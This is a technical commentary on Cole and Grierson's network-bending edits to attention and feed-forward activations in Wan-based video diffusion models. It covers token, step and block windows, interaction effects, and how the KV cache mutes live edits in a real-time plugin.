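Their appendix may explain this, because its configuration turns renormalisation off. Amplification would then multiply the whole cross-attention output by $\alpha$, which could easily change the texture. The configuration matches the count of 4,560 videos exactly, which is a good reason to think they ran it. But it sets the guidance scale to 4.5, while the main text gives 6.5. Its amplification also stops at 1.5, so the clips at 2 must have come from a different configuration. Another setting applies the edit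 "to output", which the appendix doesn't explain.

The paper has a placeholder instead of a link to its code, so the conflict stays unresolved. The tool probably didn't renormalise after amplifying, because otherwise a uniform factor would have had no effect beyond rounding error. Two runs at a factor of 1.5, one with renormalisation and one without, would check this.

The conflict hardly affects shifts of all tokens at once. Border padding makes every row of $S$ sum to 1, and every row of $A$ also sums to 1, so the rows of $SA$ do too and renormalising them changes nothing. The conflict does matter for shifts of a single token, because renormalising also changes the other tokens' weights.

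### Results for tokens, steps and blocks

The single-token runs targeted one noun per prompt: "rose", "horse", "ship", "actor" or "kiss". The resulting clips often stayed close to the unedited version even when the tool heavily transformed the noun's map. Cole and Grierson suggest that the text encoder has already spread the noun's meaning over other tokens and that other layers carry it too.

Their explanation is plausible, but the two edits differ greatly in size. If "horse" has 10% of the weight at some position, halving it removes 5% of the total weight there, while halving every token's weight removes 50%. Bending every token except "horse" would better distinguish the explanations. If the horse still moved as far as it does when all the maps move, the map for "horse" would hardly be needed to move it.

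Cole and Grierson compared edits made during the first three of ten steps (numbered 0 to 2) with edits made during the last three (7 to 9). Early edits more often changed the layout or broke up the subject, while late ones often had little effect or left only minor artefacts. Both windows have the same number of steps, so the comparison avoids the exposure problem in prompt switching, where the new prompt applies for more steps if the switch happens earlier.

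The early edits had more effect than the late ones even though they covered much less of the noise range, which makes the result stronger. The configuration doesn't list the schedule's shift, but the early window covers less of the range at a shift of either 3 or 8. At a shift of 3, the early window takes the latent from 100% noise to about 88%, and the late one takes it from 56% to zero. At a shift of 8, the early window ends at 95% and the late one starts at 77%.

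The tool may also change the early maps less. Shifting a completely flat map changes nothing, and in Cole and Grierson's visualisation of the horse prompt, the maps for "horse" and "field" become focused over the ten steps. If early maps are generally flatter, the same shift changes fewer weights at the early steps, where it has the greatest effect on the video.

The block windows are also equal in length, with six blocks each. Bending blocks 13 to 18 tended to change the clips more than bending blocks 0 to 5 or 24 to 29, though bending any one of these windows had much less effect than bending all 30 blocks. The three windows left out twelve blocks, 6 to 12 and 19 to 23, so the six most influential blocks could include some of those.

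The effect may be strongest in blocks 13 to 18 because their attention maps are more sharply focused, so the same scaling disturbs them more. Their cross-attention contributions may also be larger relative to the residual stream. Until someone matches the size of the disturbance across the three windows, the result shows only where scaling and sharpening have the most effect, which may differ from where the prompt matters most.

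### When steps and blocks interact

Cole and Grierson's results for steps and blocks could both come from a single combination of steps and blocks. The following invented numbers give the average visual difference from the unedited clip, from 0 to 1, when the tool bends only the given blocks at the given steps.

| Invented example | Steps 7–9 | Steps 0–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 0–5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
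| Blocks 13–18 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Starting from blocks 0–5 at steps 7–9, switching to the early steps adds 0.05, and switching to the middle blocks also adds 0.05. If these gains simply added up, bending the middle blocks at the early steps would give 0.15. The actual figure is 0.45, and the difference is the interaction:

$$I = 0.45 - 0.10 - 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30$$

Averaged over the table, early steps have more effect than late ones (0.275 against 0.075), and middle blocks have more effect than early blocks by the same margin. But "early steps matter" would be misleading advice for someone working in blocks 0 to 5.

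The existing corpus is large enough to measure this. Scaling and sharpening cover every combination of their step and block windows, with 315 clips for each combination. One could score every clip by its difference from the unedited clip with the same prompt and seed, compute $I$ for each of the 15 pairs, and check how often it is positive. An ordinary measure of visual difference would probably be enough at mild strengths. Strong edits can push all four scores near the top of the scale, where they can't differ much, so the interaction shrinks.

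Bending two regions in the same run raises a slightly different question, and visual differences answer it badly. Two changes of length 3 and 4 at right angles have a combined length of 5, not 7, even if neither affects the other. It is better to subtract the finished latents. With $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ for the changes from the separate edits and $\delta_{AB}$ for the change from both together, the interaction is

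$$\delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B$$

which is zero if the edits really add up. This matters for the weak results from six-block windows. Perhaps the other 24 blocks repair the damage, or perhaps bending 30 blocks has more effect only because it is five times as much bending. If repair is the reason, bending several windows together should do much more than the separate changes add up to.

### Bending a video while it plays

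Cole and colleagues built the real-time tool as a plugin for Daydream Scope, open-source software for running live video models. The plugin patches Wan's attention and feed-forward code so users can amplify activations there or add noise to them. In the feed-forward network, users can also suppress hidden activations below a threshold.

The plugin works with two models, LongLive and Krea Realtime 14B. With LongLive, it reaches about 15 frames a second at 320 by 576 pixels on one professional graphics card. LongLive adapts the small Wan model to run in a few steps with causal attention. According to *LongLive* (2025), it generates 20.7 frames a second on an H100 at Wan's usual 832 by 480 pixels, compared with 0.78 for the original Wan model. The Krea model is ten times larger and takes four steps.

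In the first of two sets of examples for hidden neurons, Cole and colleagues added the same amount of noise to all hidden neurons in the early, middle or late third of the 30 blocks. The effects ranged from coarse geometry to fine, high-frequency detail. Cole and colleagues suggest that such edits give some indication of what these parts of the network do.

This pattern would probably appear even if every block had the same role. The tool's noise presumably differs from one latent position to the next, so it is fine-grained from the start. Noise added in block 28 has almost no network left to pass through, so it reaches the output mostly unchanged, while noise added in block 3 passes through more than twenty further blocks, which can turn it into a different but coherent shape. Adding smooth noise, with similar values at neighbouring positions, would help distinguish the two explanations.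 If late blocks deal only with detail, even smooth noise there should not change the geometry.

Equal noise in the hidden layers may also disturb the residual stream by different amounts, so the kind of change is more informative here than its size.

The second set tripled different ranges of hidden neurons in the first ten blocks, and each range produced a different version of the scene. The interface can select a single neuron, but the published examples show only ranges. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the examples show that different samples of neurons have different effects, but not that neighbouring neurons share a function.

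Numbered targets also don't transfer between the two supported models. The first ten blocks are a third of LongLive's 30 but a quarter of the 40 in Krea's model.

### How earlier frames mute a change

Because a live model reuses the cached self-attention keys and values of earlier frames, each new position reads from both old and new frames. If $\rho$ is the share of its attention that goes to the cache, one head's output is

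$$o = \rho\, o_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\, o_{\text{new}}$$

where $o_{\text{old}}$ and $o_{\text{new}}$ are the weighted averages of the old and new values. Suppose a user moves a slider and this changes $o_{\text{new}}$ by $\delta$. The old values were computed before the change, so at first the output changes by only $(1-\rho)\delta$. With 80% of the attention on the cache, four fifths of the change is missing. This repeats in every block, and each self-attention sublayer pulls the new frame back towards the old ones.

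*LongLive* describes the same problem for prompt changes. Cross-attention keeps adding the old prompt's content to the frames, and self-attention stores it in the cache. After a switch, the model may follow the new prompt late or not at all. Emptying the cache makes the model respond to the new prompt but causes an abrupt visual change between frames.

One LongLive configuration caches the nine most recent latent frames and the first three. Nine latent frames are about 36 video frames, so at 15 frames a second the recent part of the cache is replaced in about 2.4 seconds. The first three stay until the user resets the cache, so a bend that starts after the opening of the video always competes with them. Newer frames may also carry traces of the old state after the older frames have left the cache, because the model read those older frames while generating the newer ones.

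When the prompt changes, LongLive keeps the generated frames but recomputes their keys and values with the new prompt. This adds about 6% to the time to generate a ten-second video with one prompt switch. The plugin could do the same when the bend changes, by running the existing frames through the bent network to rebuild the cache. This would take more compute if a slider moved constantly, and might work less well, since LongLive was trained with recomputation for new prompts but not for bent activations. Krea's model also recomputes its cache and adjusts how strongly new frames attend to it, to limit the build-up of errors.

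Caching interferes with the tool's purpose, which is to give users a feel for the network. The same slider position can produce different pictures depending on where the slider was a few seconds earlier, and a block that seems unimportant may just be slow to show its effect. A fair comparison requires starting each setting from the same seed with an empty cache. Cole and colleagues have not yet formally evaluated the tool, but they plan to run studies with artists and to measure what particular layers and groups of neurons do.

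### The purple tulip

The best example of a token target uses the prompt "a purple tulip flower". Cole and colleagues varied the cross-attention amplitude of "purple tulip" between 0 and 1, which changed the flower's colour but kept the composition. At first this seems to contradict the earlier sweep, in which bending one noun often had very little effect.

But the edits are quite different. The sweep scaled, rotated or amplified a noun's map, with amplification no lower than 0.5. The tulip example lowers it to 0 and removes an adjective along with the noun. "Flower" stays at full strength, so the prompt still gives the model something to draw in the same place. A token could easily affect a flower's colour even if its map has little control over the flower's position.

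Renormalisation may differ too, and with it the weight that goes to "flower" and the filler tokens, which could also affect the colour.

LongLive also has different weights from the Wan model in the sweep, takes fewer steps and uses causal attention, and such changes can alter how well a method works. *Adapting VACE for Real-Time Autoregressive Video Diffusion* (2026) reuses a set of pretrained control weights in real-time models without retraining them. The weights still provide structural control, but they reproduce reference images much less faithfully than they do in the ordinary version, a loss the paper attributes to causal attention.

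The tulip is also a single published example, while the sweep's conclusion covers 1,590 clips with one targeted noun. An easy direct comparison would be to lower "horse", "rose" and the other nouns to 0 in both models, with the same seeds and with renormalisation on and off. If the nouns fade in LongLive but not in Wan, the difference comes from the model. If they fade in both, the sweep missed the effect because it never removed a noun completely.
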